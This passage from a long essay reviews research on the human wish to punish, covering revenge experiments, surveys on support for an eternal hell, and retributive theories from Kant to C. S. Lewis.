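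Of 13,240 replies, 1,360 (about one in ten) reported a wrong of this kind and included these ratings. The average rating was 3.26, a little above the middle of the scale, and the ratings formed roughly a bell curve around it. If a rating above 3 counts as wanting to punish, somewhat more than half of these replies, or about one in eighteen of all replies, reported a wish to punish. Each reply covered an hour, and the messages came between nine in the morning and nine at night, so this works out at about two such wishes per person every three days. This rough estimate suggests that the wish to punish is a normal part of life.

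Most of these wishes were for *third-party punishment*, which is punishment of a wrong that did not harm the person who wants it punished, rather than for revenge. The person who wanted punishment was the victim in only 12 per cent of cases, had witnessed the wrong in 23 per cent, and had only heard about it in 65 per cent. Victims did not want to punish significantly more than other people did, once the researchers had allowed for how bad the act seemed and who was involved.

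The wish to see the guilty suffer was also widespread. Stable differences between people accounted for only about 27 per cent of the variation in ratings. The rest came from differences between occasions, including random noise in the answers. Older people, conservatives and those who cared most about being moral were more punitive, but the event mattered more than the person judging it. This supports the claim that many people feel a duty to punish, and it fits badly with the idea that punishers are a distinct type.

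However, this is evidence for only a mild wish. Making a thief return a bicycle raises the punishment score even if nobody wants the thief to suffer. The study also measured what people wanted, and they may not have acted on it. A newer diary study, *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, followed 257 people through 1,507 breaches of social norms and asked what they did. People were more likely to confront the offender if they were the victim or had more power, and more likely to gossip if the breach was severe or they had less power. One of the researchers writes in *In daily life, not all punishments are created equal* that gossip was a more common punishment than confrontation or avoidance.

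Fewer people say they take revenge, even for wrongs done to them. *What is malevolence?* cites a large German survey in which about 12 per cent of people in 2021 agreed that they take revenge if they suffer a serious wrong.

### Who would build a hell?

At the other extreme, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey on whether people want the guilty to suffer forever. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the answers of 1,084. They dropped people who failed an attention check, did not say they had answered with complete honesty, or gave no believable age. They also dropped anyone whose answers to two questions on different pages added up to more than 110 per cent: what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life, and what share deserves unbearable pain forever.

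There were three main statements, each with a seven-point scale of agreement:

- If hell did not exist, or stopped existing, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
- Given the power, I would build a system to make "deserving people feel unbearable pain forever".
- We should have such a system in the world.

To be counted, a person who agreed also had to choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel extreme, unbearable pain, and to answer that at least 1 per cent of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever. The table shows how much difference these two extra conditions make.

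| Statement | Agreed: US, UK | Agreed: China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Met the full rule: US, UK, Pakistan | Met the full rule: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create the system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| We should have the system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |

In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed that we should create hell, but only 25 per cent both agreed and chose "forever" when asked how long the suffering should last. Only 10.5 per cent also thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. So about half of the Pakistanis who agreed with a statement endorsing suffering "forever" chose a shorter duration when asked about it separately. Some may have wanted hell only as a threat to keep people in line, but many were probably not reading closely. Agreement is the punitive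 answer to all three statements, so a person who tends to agree with any statement would appear to hold extreme views.

The full rule guards against this fairly well. Someone answering at random has a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with the statement about hell and a 1 in 11 chance of picking "forever" from the 11 durations on offer, and almost any position of the slider gives at least 1 per cent. The chance of meeting all three conditions is about 4 per cent, so even a sample made up entirely of random clickers would fall well short of 11 per cent, let alone 25. People who always choose the most extreme answer would distort the results more, but the check on the two shares removes anyone who pushed both sliders to the top. The researchers also tried a stricter sample of 748 people and found similar but somewhat less punitive results.

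Careful filtering can't make up for a poor sample, though. Only 13 per cent of the Pakistani participants met the conditions for inclusion, the lowest rate of any country, and those who did still contradicted themselves. People who answer online surveys for money also aren't typical of their countries. The high single-question figures came from participants recruited through one online service and the low ones from those recruited through another, so differences between the services may explain part of the gap between countries. The researchers used professional translators, but a phrase such as "deserving people" may still not mean quite the same thing in every language.

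The answers about humanity's share may overstate how many people the participants were ready to condemn. More than half of the participants answered 1 per cent or more, and a quarter answered 7 per cent or more. One per cent of the world's people is about 80 million, far more than all the tyrants and serial killers alive. But a participant who had only 8,000 murderers in mind would have had to answer 0.0001 per cent, and may have moved the slider to 1 just to show that the number was not zero. This explanation is less convincing for answers of 7 per cent or more.

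The researchers suspect that many people read the question quickly and answered to express disapproval of evil people. Even a considered answer may not predict what a person would do. Agreeing that a hell should exist takes no effort, and presumably few of those who agreed have had to listen to anyone scream. The researchers reply that sufficiently powerful AI might make carrying out a wish as easy as answering a survey. That would remove the effort and the need to hear the screaming, but people might still think longer if they knew their answer would be carried out.

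The survey also provides some evidence on whether sadists and punishers are different people. Wanting hell created had a modest correlation of 0.25 (where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one) with scores on a sadism questionnaire, chosen because none of its items mention people who deserve to suffer. Differences in sadism account for only about 6 per cent of the differences in people's ranking on the hell question, so other motives could explain much of the rest. Wanting hell created also had correlations of between 0.26 and 0.37 with agreement with items on fanaticism, such as the belief that some sources of knowledge are always correct and should never be doubted.

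### Believing in hell

In the Pew Research Center's 2023–24 Religious Landscape Study, 55 per cent of American adults said they believed in hell, nearly three times the share of the American and British participants who agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist. This probably overstates the gap somewhat, because those American participants were unusually irreligious. Atheists and agnostics made up 39 per cent of them, but only about 14 per cent of a second American sample that better matched the national population.

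Religious believers have good reasons not to build a hell of their own. Christianity and Islam both reserve the final judgment for God, so most believers would call it blasphemy. Many Christians also think that God will eventually save everyone, or that the wicked will cease to exist. And people who are sure that God will punish the guilty may feel less need to do it themselves. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that religiosity in general makes people more punitive, but that belief in powerful gods who intervene in the world makes them less so. In their own study, religious people were no more eager to punish than others, apart from a small indirect effect through caring more about being moral.

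People who don't believe in hell can still want one. China, where most people are atheist or agnostic, was among the three countries with the highest rates under the full rule. Most British people are atheist or agnostic too, but Britain was in the same low range as the more Christian United States. Adding up the world's 2.4 billion Christians and 2 billion Muslims would therefore be a poor way to estimate the number of potential builders of hell, and a secular society could still contain some.

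### Like with like

The claim that there are few sadists and many punishers is well supported for mild forms of both. About 7 per cent of students report everyday sadism, while ordinary people want to punish someone every day or two, usually for wrongs that did them no harm. The people in the punishment study wanted something to happen to a real offender, so the fair comparison is with people who want to hurt a real victim for pleasure. That excludes the millions who merely enjoy violent films and brutal sports, though the contrast would be weaker if they counted as sadists.

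For extreme forms, the gap is much smaller and may not exist. On single questions, the shares are almost the same: 18 to 20 per cent of the American and British participants would create a hell for the evil, and nearly 17 per cent of people in the dark-traits survey would make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell themselves. When only consistent answers count, 11 to 14 per cent in those two countries support eternal punishment and about 3 per cent of people in the dark-traits survey give dark answers throughout, which makes punishers about four times as common. Neither comparison is exact, because the samples differ, the 17 per cent probably includes people who want revenge, and the 3 per cent covers other dark traits besides sadism.

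The 7 per cent of mild sadists should not be compared with the 11 to 25 per cent who would have the guilty suffer forever, because the second group has agreed to something far worse. That group should be compared with people who would make the innocent suffer forever for enjoyment, but none of these surveys covered that. Presumably very few people would do so, in which case the extreme comparison would favour the argument after all. But that guess may be wrong, since most people would also have guessed that very few would vote to create hell.

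## Does punishing the guilty satisfy the wish to punish?

A wish to punish can be very common and still do limited harm if it goes away once the offender has been punished. Psychologists have mostly studied whether it does by having someone cheat a volunteer in a small way and then letting the volunteer retaliate. In most of these experiments the punisher is also the victim, so they test revenge more directly than they test the duty of a judge or citizen who was not wronged.

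### How punishers feel afterwards

The best-known experiment seems to show that punishing makes people feel worse. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) describes an investment game for groups of four. Players could keep their money or put it into a common pot, to which the experimenters added 40 per cent before dividing it equally. If everyone put in a dollar, everyone got back $1.40, but a player who put in a dollar alone got back only 35 cents. Each of the 48 students played with three players controlled by a computer, though few doubted that these were other students. One of the computer's players, always presented as female, sent a message urging everyone to cooperate and then stopped cooperating herself. On average, she ended up with $5.59 and the students with $2.51.

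One group of students could then fine the other players anonymously, paying five cents for every fifteen they took away. A second group never heard of fines. A third group, the forecasters, imagined being able to fine the others and predicted how they would feel. The researchers left out three students who had played selfishly themselves, so each group had 15 members. Of the 15 who could fine the free rider, 14 did, spending an average of 51 cents to take $1.53 from her.

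On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better, the mood of the students who could punish averaged 3.52, against 4.79 for those who could not. The forecasters had expected 4.53. At first both groups thought about the free rider a great deal. Ten minutes later, the punishers still rated their preoccupation with her at 4.33 out of 7, while the others had dropped to 2.67. Carlsmith and colleagues think that brooding kept the punishers' mood low and that the low mood made them brood more, though in groups this small the statistical support for either step was marginal. Yet every punisher said they would have felt worse if they had not been able to punish.

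A further experiment with 75 students repeated the result and added a group who watched another player fine the free rider. Mood averaged 3.74 among the punishers, 4.33 among the watchers and 4.58 among students who never heard of fines. The last two figures were too close to tell apart, so watching the punishment had no detectable effect on mood. Most citizens are in the watchers' position when a court sentences someone. If the result applies to them, only the few people who do the punishing feel the discomfort, and the public has no reason from it to ask for less punishment.

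Later experiments suggest that revenge feels less unpleasant than earlier work implied. Medical Xpress (2016) describes three in which about 200 people each rated their feelings after reading short news reports, including one on the killing of Osama bin Laden. *Feeling Bad About Feeling Good?* (Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer, 2024) summarizes that work as showing that satisfaction at getting even can come with discontent. The Psychologist describes another experiment, in which one player kept blasting the participant with noise. Participants then chose which player to blast in return, but on some trials the computer secretly chose for them, which let the researchers compare punishing the right person with punishing the wrong one. According to the German science news service idw, people who wanted revenge felt better after taking it, but a follow-up found that they felt even better when nobody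 was punished. That agrees with Carlsmith and colleagues on the most important comparison, between punishing and not punishing.

People might also play down their enjoyment because it looks bad. Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer found that observers condemned an avenger more if he felt good about his revenge. But when people imagined being the avenger, they did not expect pleasure to make them look less moral, so they may see little reason to hide it.

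As with cruelty, a low mood afterwards does not show whether the punisher wants to punish again. The students in the investment game had only one chance to fine the free rider, so nobody knows how many would have taken a second. The first experiment suggests that some would have. Of the six feelings the researchers measured, "vengeful" showed the largest gap between the groups, with the punishers feeling more vengeful. They apparently still wanted revenge after taking it, though the offer of a fine may itself have given them the idea.

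### Punishing without expecting to enjoy it

If people punish in the hope of feeling better, repeated disappointment should eventually put them off. Mario Gollwitzer and Brad Bushman (2012) asked whether victims of injustice punish for that reason. Their participants punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected it to improve their mood, according to In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?*, a short overview of revenge research. This supports the claim that a duty to punish does not depend on pleasure and so cannot end because the pleasure fades.

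Some avengers clearly seek pleasure. Carlsmith and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which angry people who believed that venting would help them were more aggressive than those who did not. The difference vanished when the experimenters gave them a pill and said it would freeze their mood, since they then had no reason to expect retaliation to make them feel better. In six studies with 1,516 people, Chester and DeWall, in *Combating the sting of rejection with the pleasure of revenge*, also found that people retaliate to repair their mood after a rejection. Fradera (2017), in *Revenge really is sweet*, points out that people who feel excluded sometimes lash out at others who had nothing to do with it, which is hard to explain as a search for justice.

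The difference may lie in what has happened to the punisher. A rejected person is hurt but may have no injustice to put right. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that people who judge a case from outside, as jurors do, mostly want the offender to get what he deserves, while direct victims also want to feel better. If so, punishment from duty would depend less on pleasure than revenge does, and mood would matter less to a judge than the investment game suggests, since everyone in the game was a victim.

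### What closes a case

A punisher who does not want pleasure may still want something he can get. In *Rage and reason*, Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) tested whether news of a punishment stops anger from spreading to other cases. They told 133 students they were taking part in two unrelated studies. In the first, most watched a film clip of a man beating up a helpless teenager. Beforehand, some heard that the man was caught and properly punished, some heard that he got off on a technicality, and some heard nothing about his fate. A fourth group did not see the clip.

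In the second study, the students judged four people whose carelessness or dishonesty had harmed someone. One was a parking attendant who left a car with a faulty brake at the top of a hill. Another was a foreman who kept an assembly line running with a loose safety guard, and a worker lost two fingers as a result. The students rated how far each person was to blame, how much punishment he deserved and how much he should pay.

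All three groups who saw the clip were about equally angry. Among those who thought the attacker had escaped punishment, differences in anger accounted for about half of the differences in harshness towards the parking attendant and the others. In each of the other groups, they accounted for 3 per cent or less. Students who thought he had gone unpunished also took little account of whether a person had meant harm, once the researchers allowed for their anger. No student guessed that the two studies were connected.

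The students who heard that justice had been done stayed angry, but their anger no longer made them harsher to other people, which looks like completion without satiation. However, anger also had no such effect on the students who heard nothing about the attacker's fate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that knowing an attacker got away keeps the wish to punish active than that punishment ends it. It also suggests that failing to punish the guilty could strengthen the wish to punish. A public that keeps hearing of traitors who got away, for example, might become harsher towards people accused of quite different things.

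An offender's bad luck can apparently satisfy part of the wish to punish him. In-Mind cites research from 1979 in which observers were less inclined to punish an offender once they learned he had suffered some misfortune. If they had wanted to punish for its own sake, his misfortune should have made no difference.

Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, distinguish this wish for the offender to suffer from a wish for him to understand, which has become the main rival explanation of what satisfies punishers. Eder, Mitschke and Gollwitzer (2020), in *What stops revenge taking?*, report a result that favours the suffering explanation. In four experiments with 191 people in all, participants punished an offender with noise, saw his reaction and then punished him again. They chose a milder punishment the second time especially if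 he had looked in pain. Looking sad did not lead to a milder punishment, and neither did telling participants that he was suffering.

This study measures what people do next, which the mood studies do not. It shows that the wish to punish weakened as participants acted on it, at least over a few minutes. They may have felt that they had reached their goal, or they may have felt sorry for the man they were punishing. In either case they had to see his pain, unlike an official who signs sentences in another city.

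### What the offender has to understand

In the investment game, the free rider never answered, so the players who fined her did not know whether she had learned anything or even noticed. This might explain why they went on brooding.

In *What makes revenge satisfactory*, Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009) varied whether an offender suffered through the participant's revenge or through bad luck, and whether he showed that he understood the reason. They measured how readily participants recognized words related to aggression, rather than asking how satisfied they felt. The theory is that such words come to mind less easily once a person has reached an aggressive goal. Participants showed the clearest signs of having reached that goal when they had taken revenge and the offender signalled that he understood why.

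APS Observer's *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (2011) describes a later experiment by Gollwitzer and two colleagues. Pairs solved anagrams to win raffle tickets, and the partner, who worked for the researchers, claimed nearly all of them. When given the chance to take tickets away, about 60 per cent of participants took as many as they could, leaving the partner with far fewer than a fair split. Some of these avengers then received a reply in which the partner connected the loss with their own selfishness, while others received an indignant reply. Only the avengers whose partner understood why they had lost tickets were more satisfied than people who had taken no revenge.

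*Get the Message* (Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, 2014) tested whether punishers need the offender to change, not only to understand. Princeton University's *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014) describes one of its three studies, in which a participant's partner tried to keep all the money the two had earned together. After the participant cut the partner's earnings, some partners sent no reply, some admitted to being greedy but saw nothing wrong with it, and some said that they now saw what was wrong and should not behave like that. Only punishers who received this last reply were more satisfied than people who had not been able to punish. Among punishers, only those whose partner had changed agreed that everybody had got what they deserved.

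Funk and colleagues also found that people could predict their satisfaction accurately if they knew whether the offender would respond. So the forecasters in the investment game may have been wrong because they pictured a free rider who was sorry, rather than because they misjudged revenge in general.

Feeling satisfied does not show how much punishment a person would give up in exchange for being understood. Molnar and colleagues measured this in a preregistered experiment. They recruited 1,959 people online and paired them up to adjust 50 sliders for equal pay. One person in each pair divided the work, but could only leave the other person, the victim, with 40 or 45 of the sliders. The victim did not know about this restriction, so the partner seemed very unfair. After exclusions, 805 victims remained in the analysis.

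Each victim then learned that they and their partner would each get a surprise bonus of a dollar. The victim could leave the partner's bonus alone or cut it by 50 or 90 cents, at no cost to the victim. After a 90-cent cut, the partner would receive ten cents and never know that there had been more. The 50-cent cut came with a different message for each group of victims.

| Message with the 50-cent cut | No cut | 50-cent cut | 90-cent cut |
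|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| Your bonus has been reduced | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| Reduced because you were unfair | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| Your partner reduced it because you were unfair | 32% | 34% | 34% |

When victims could tell the offender why he was being punished, the share who chose the harshest cut fell from 43 to 25 per cent. The share who let him off hardly changed, so the shift was mainly from severe to milder punishment. Victims accepted a smaller loss for the offender so that he would know the reason for it. When they could tell him only that he had lost money, which they expected to make him feel bad, the effect was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Molnar and colleagues conclude that few people want suffering alone, but with about 200 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest desire for it.

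A quarter of the victims still preferred to take the extra 40 cents without sending a message. An earlier, hypothetical version of the choice let people combine any cut with any message, and 23 per cent of those who took the whole bonus sent no message. One wrote that the partner did not deserve an explanation. People like that might be satisfied once the partner had lost the money, whether or not the partner repented.

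### Whether suffering is enough

*Does suffering suffice?* (Bauer and Poama, 2020) examined a much more serious offense than stealing raffle tickets. It tested a claim by Michael Moore, a leading retributivist philosopher, that justice requires nothing of punishment except that the guilty suffer as they deserve. About 900 people read about a man serving ten years for rape. A head injury had made him harmless, and his sentence would not deter anyone else, so the usual practical reasons for punishing him were gone. The researchers varied how he felt in prison and whether he tried to make amends by writing apologies to the victim and asking to work for an organization that helps abused women. Readers then rated how fully justice had been done, from 0 to 10.

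| The prisoner's state | Made no amends | Tried to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 4.93 | 6.27 |
| Neither happy nor unhappy | 5.43 | 6.49 |
| Very unhappy | 5.61 | 6.72 |

Misery raised readers' ratings of justice, but they saw more justice in the happy prisoner who tried to make amends than in the miserable one who did not. Trying to make amends added about 1.2 points, and going from very happy to very unhappy added just under 0.6. The comparison is slightly biased against suffering, because the man lost ten years of freedom in every version and the sentences about amends took up more of the text. Neither misery nor remorse brought the average near 10. Some readers may have thought ten years too short and others too long.

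The same people seemed much more or less retributive depending on how they were asked. When asked an open-ended question about the most important aim of punishment, 12 per cent mentioned suffering. Given a list of five aims, 24 per cent put giving offenders what they deserve first. Yet 70 per cent placed themselves in the upper half of a scale on whether criminals deserve to suffer even if it does no good to anybody. The wish to see wrongdoers suffer is therefore widespread, but for most people it is one of several purposes of punishment, and achieving the others may be enough for them to stop punishing.

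### Deterrence, or a habit that feeds itself

The psychologist McCullough, in *What Does Revenge Want?*, thinks that avengers want "a reformed scoundrel", someone who sees that he did wrong and will not do it again. Once they have that, he says, their desire for revenge is satisfied. He complains that the findings from the investment game have been turned into a truism that revenge never satisfies anyone, although Gollwitzer's experiments show that it can.

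On this view, the wish to punish ends when the danger does. The slider experiment gives this view some support, because victims who thought the smaller cut would improve the partner's behaviour were more likely to choose it. But this belief accounted for only about a sixth of the effect of giving a reason. Most people who wanted the partner to understand seem to have wanted it for its own sake.

APS Observer reports that McCullough and two colleagues argue that revenge evolved partly to deter people other than the offender. Reforming one offender doesn't achieve this, because there will always be strangers who haven't been warned. An evolutionary function need not be a conscious aim, so someone who punishes a cheat may not be thinking about strangers at all. But a ruler who did punish to warn others would have a reason to keep punishing even after each offender had repented.

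A gloomier possibility is that revenge works like an addiction. APS Observer notes that a part of the brain that becomes active while people contemplate punishing a cheat also responds to cocaine and nicotine. Addicts often go on wanting a drug after they have stopped enjoying it. An avenger like that would go on wanting to punish even after the offender apologized, or after punishing made him feel worse. The punishers in the investment game, who were in a lower mood and more vengeful, would fit this description.

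A shared brain region is weak evidence that revenge is addictive, because the region processes rewards in general. The 2026 study that followed 469 undergraduates comes closer to showing a habit, since those who enjoyed an aggressive act more were more aggressive in the next round. But it measured aggression, which need not be punishment of someone guilty. In the experiments with replies, the avengers' satisfaction depended heavily on what the offender wrote. A smoker's satisfaction doesn't depend on a reply, so these experiments fit the comparison with addiction badly. To show that revenge is addictive, researchers would have to find people who gave up more and more to keep punishing an offender who had already been punished and had repented.

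### When the offender does not admit it

If punishment ends when the offender gets the message, its natural limit is fairly low and does not rise with the punisher's power. A dictator needs no more remorse from a thief than a shopkeeper does. The message may not even require suffering. In experiments reported in *Punishment*, a Cognitive Science Society paper, people expected punishments that communicated something to work just as well when they imposed no loss on the offender. For ordinary wrongs, this counts against the claim that the suffering the guilty still owe can keep growing.

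But such a limit depends on the offender. A dead man cannot repent, nor can an innocent one without lying. A heretic may understand why the court is punishing him and still believe he is right. Funk told Princeton University that researchers had yet to find out when people believe a change of heart is real. A tribunal that expects prisoners to lie may not believe any of their confessions.

A punisher who gets no admission might give up or punish more, but Eder and colleagues found some evidence against the second possibility. Offenders who reacted angrily to their punishment did not receive more of it afterwards than those who stayed calm, even when they were plainly angry with the punisher. However, the punishments were blasts of noise between strangers, and a defiant prisoner may provoke a government more than an angry opponent provokes a student.

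Harsh punishment can also delay the admission that would end it. CORDIS, the European Union's service for research results, reports on a project in which offenders who thought the punisher was spiteful or self-serving became hostile and less willing to change. If the punisher answers hostility with more severity, and the offender takes that for spite, neither has a reason to stop first. This spiral is possible, but the project did not observe it because it did not follow people through repeated rounds.

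It is also uncertain whether an admission is enough after a serious crime. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, a review of research on crime victims, found only one study of this question. In that study, whether the offender had acknowledged the wrong made no difference to how much victims wanted revenge several years later. The acknowledgment may have helped only in the first months, or the wrong may have been too great for an apology to be enough.

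The experiments on messages involve a few dollars, some raffle tickets or an unpleasant noise, and nearly all have a single offender who can reply within minutes. They suggest that people can satisfy their wish to punish one person. That limits how severely and how long they punish him, but not how many people they consider guilty. In *What makes displaced revenge taste sweet*, Sjöström, Magraw-Mickelson and Gollwitzer (2018) studied revenge on people who only shared a group with the offender, and found more of it when the group seemed close-knit. A punisher who holds a whole people responsible may not accept one member's apology as an answer from the rest.

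## Does the idea of desert limit how much suffering is enough?

A sadist may get tired or bored after tormenting a man for an hour, but his motive sets no limit on how much suffering is enough. If a judge imprisons a man because he deserves five years, that reason ends after five years, and by the judge's own standard every further day is wrong. So a duty to punish may end even though it doesn't depend on pleasure, which is a serious objection to the argument that punishment done from duty may not run out.

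Philosophers' definition of retributive justice supports the objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) defines it partly by a ban on punishing the innocent and on punishing the guilty more than they deserve. *Proportionality*, the rule that punishment must match the seriousness of the wrong, is therefore part of the theory. A judge who punishes beyond that limit wrongs the offender much as he would wrong an innocent man, because no offence justifies the excess.

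A rule that punishment must match the wrong limits suffering only if the wrong has a definite size. People have measured wrongs in very different ways, and some careful thinkers have concluded that a single sin can deserve eternal punishment.

### An eye for an eye

The best-known measure is the biblical "eye for an eye", which lawyers call the *lex talionis*, or law of retaliation. Fish (2008), in *An eye for an eye*, reads it as an early statement of restraint and says that those who quote it as a licence for cruelty, as people often do, are mistaken. *The Evolution of Retribution*, a paper on hell and divine anger, quotes the economist Robert Frank making the same point. A man who has lost an eye may want to kill his attacker, but the rule allows him to take only an eye.

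Taken literally, the rule that an offender should suffer what he inflicted and no more also limits the total suffering from punishment. However powerful the punisher is, punishment can't cause more suffering than the crimes did, as long as the punisher counts each wrong only once. If ten men together blind one man and a court blinds all ten, the punishment causes ten times as much suffering as the crime.

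Hardly anyone wants to apply the rule of an eye for an eye (lex talionis) literally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality*, it is too lenient for a thief who stole ten dollars and would lose only ten dollars, and too harsh for a torturer whom the state would have to torture again and again. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has proposed that a punishment need only share some or all of the features that made the offence wrong. This avoids the absurd results, but the looser rule no longer sets a definite amount of punishment. In *What do we need from an account of lex talionis?*, Bennett (2026) thinks that anyone who wants to rescue the rule must first explain why we should want punishments to be proportionate at all.

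### Permission and duty

Desert can give a judge either permission or a duty to punish. Philosophers call the permissive view *negative retributivism*. It holds that a wrongdoer loses his right not to be punished, up to a limit, but that the reason for punishing him must come from some other good, such as deterrence. Suppose that both views allow at most five years for a thief's crime. A judge who takes the permissive view will give the thief eighteen months if that is enough to deter others. A judge who thinks that desert is itself a reason to punish has some reason to give him the full five years.

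Even philosophers who hold the stronger view usually treat the limit on punishment as firmer than the duty to punish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a lenient sentence does not seem to wrong anyone in particular, and that any system with plea bargains has to accept some lenient sentences. Berman (2020) describes the agreement on proportionality as superficial, partly because philosophers disagree about whether a sentence can be disproportionate for being too lenient.

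Most retributivists would also let one offender go if that allowed them to punish two others who deserved it equally, so they evidently think two deserved punishments are better than one. A retributivist can therefore accept a limit on how much each offender is punished and still want to punish as many offenders as possible. Cost is usually what stops him. American states spent more than $51 billion on prisons and other corrections in 2015. According to the encyclopedia's entry, it is implausible that giving people what they deserve could justify such costs without a large benefit in preventing crime.

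### Kant's island

Immanuel Kant would not have weighed the harm a punishment does against its benefits. Duindam's *How can punishment be justified?* reprints the passage in which Kant imagines that the people of an island agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. Although no society will remain for the punishment to protect, Kant says that they must execute the last murderer in their prison before they leave, so that everyone receives what his deeds deserve and the people do not share the guilt for his crime. He calls the law of punishment a *categorical imperative*, a command that binds us whatever we want. For the same reason, he thinks, a court should refuse a condemned man's offer to undergo dangerous medical experiments in return for his life.

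Kant's example of the islanders shows that a duty can be unconditional, and not depend on anyone's enjoyment, yet still come to an end. Kant says that nobody may punish out of hatred, and that people have a duty to forgive one another, though not to put up meekly with wrongs. He also requires the execution to be free of any mistreatment that would degrade the condemned man. The islanders' duty ends when the last murderer is dead, and they can then board their ships.

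Kant's treatment of theft is less reassuring. He reasons that a thief makes everyone's property insecure, including his own, and should therefore lose all rights to property. The thief then depends on the state for his keep and has to work in return. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant would reduce him to the status of a slave for a time, or permanently if the state sees fit. So Kant fixes the penalty for murder but lets officials decide how long a thief must do forced labour, up to the rest of his life.

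### Lewis against the cure

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, made the best-known modern case that desert limits punishment, although his most famous sentence on punishment seems to support the other side. In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, he writes that a robber baron's cruelty may sometimes sleep and his greed may at some point be satisfied, but that people who torment us for our own good "will torment us without end" because their conscience approves. He describes the greed as something that can be satisfied, but says only that the cruelty may sleep.

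The 1949 essay followed a public controversy in England over the death penalty. The tormentors Lewis describes are reformers who believe that punishing a man because he deserves it is mere revenge, and that the only decent reasons to punish are to deter others or to mend the offender. Lewis argues that this view endangers the offender, because desert is the only link between punishment and justice. He says we can ask whether a deterrent deters or a cure works, but it makes no sense to ask whether either is just. In his view, someone who asks only whether a punishment works has stopped treating the offender as a person with rights.

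Abandoning desert also changes who decides when an offender has suffered enough. When judges sentence by desert, anyone can object that a penalty is more than the crime deserves, because that is a moral question on which everyone is entitled to an opinion. Lewis recalls that when penalties in eighteenth-century England offended the public's conscience too violently, juries refused to convict, and reform eventually followed. But only experts can say what deters or cures. If an ordinary person protests that a treatment is out of proportion to the offence, the experts can reply that nobody was talking about desert and show their statistics.

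The offender then loses his definite sentence, because he is treated as a patient who has to stay until he is cured, and only the people who hold him can say when that is. Lewis had read a letter in a left-wing weekly that wanted the law to treat a certain offence as a disease. Its writer complained that offenders left gaol after a fixed term and went back to surroundings where they would probably relapse. Lewis observes that the writer was objecting to their release, not their imprisonment.

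Lewis argues that deterrence has no built-in limit either, and that it does not even require a guilty man. Punishing a man as an example frightens the public as long as people believe he is guilty, so a state that can fake a trial can use an innocent man just as well. A government with the power to cure people by force can also call any opinion it dislikes a disease. Lewis feared for Christians, since one school of psychology already regarded religion as a neurosis. He adds that even mercy depends on desert, because pardoning someone means accepting that he is guilty and letting him off. If crime is treated as a disease, it can no more be pardoned than a gumboil can.

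Lewis's famous sentence therefore combines two claims. The first is that his reformers do not tire, because their conscience approves of what they do. That could be equally true of a judge who believes in retribution. The second is that they never finish, because their theory sets no limit. Lewis thinks the judge's theory does set one. So he supports the claim that duty outlasts pleasure, but not the claim that a duty to give people what they deserve has no end. Babbage, in *C. S. Lewis and the Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, quotes a passage from Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength* that makes the same point. A villain explains that the old idea of punishment hindered the authorities because "desert was finite", whereas treatment could continue until they declared it a success.

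Babbage thinks California later proved Lewis right. In the early 1950s its prisons introduced group therapy and other treatments. Over the next two decades, the median time felony prisoners served before their first release rose from 20 to 36 months, twice the national average. Prisoners who refused to cooperate with the treatment stayed longer. The figures fit Lewis's prediction, but other changes in that period could also have lengthened sentences, and a median of three years is far short of "without end".

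### The reply from Melbourne

Norval Morris and Donald Buckle, a lawyer and a psychiatrist in the new criminology department at the University of Melbourne, answered Lewis in an Australian journal. They objected that he imagined a list of the punishment each crime deserves, which suits a quarrel between a criminal and a victim but ignores the people whom criminals might hurt next. Christianity Today's *Review of Current Religious Thought* quotes their point that every civilized society already ignores desert when it deals with delinquent children, habitual criminals and people on probation. They agreed that nobody should have absolute power over prisoners, but thought the courts could keep the experts "on tap and yet not on top" by supervising them.

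A court needs some standard for judging that a treatment has lasted too long. If the standard is public safety, a prisoner who might still be dangerous has no grounds to object when the experts ask for another year. Morris and Buckle also proposed that the law should never deny the humanity of even the most depraved criminal. This standard would rule out some treatments altogether, but it does not limit how long the others may last.

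In his answer, Lewis also addressed the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who had argued that the only question is whether a law promotes the well-being of society. Lewis said that if a community may pursue its happiness by any means, it may some day find frame-ups and witch-hunts useful. He conceded to Morris and Buckle that children need different treatment, but he did not want adults reduced to the level of children. He asked only that desert come first ("After that, as you please"), and wrote that he would be glad if punishments protected society and cured offenders too.

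That last concession could remove the limit. A thief who deserves a month in prison deserves some loss of liberty, and if that is all Lewis requires, the experts could keep the thief for ten years. The limit holds only if desert justifies the whole length of the sentence. Morris himself later came closer to this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his later work for *limiting retributivism*, in which desert sets rough outer limits and other aims, such as protecting the public, determine the sentence within them.

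Lewis's juries are good evidence that a shared sense of desert can restrain a harsh law, but they restrained it because they were milder than the law. A public harsher than its judges can use the same right to an opinion to demand more punishment, and the survey about creating a hell suggests that some people would.

### An infinite offence

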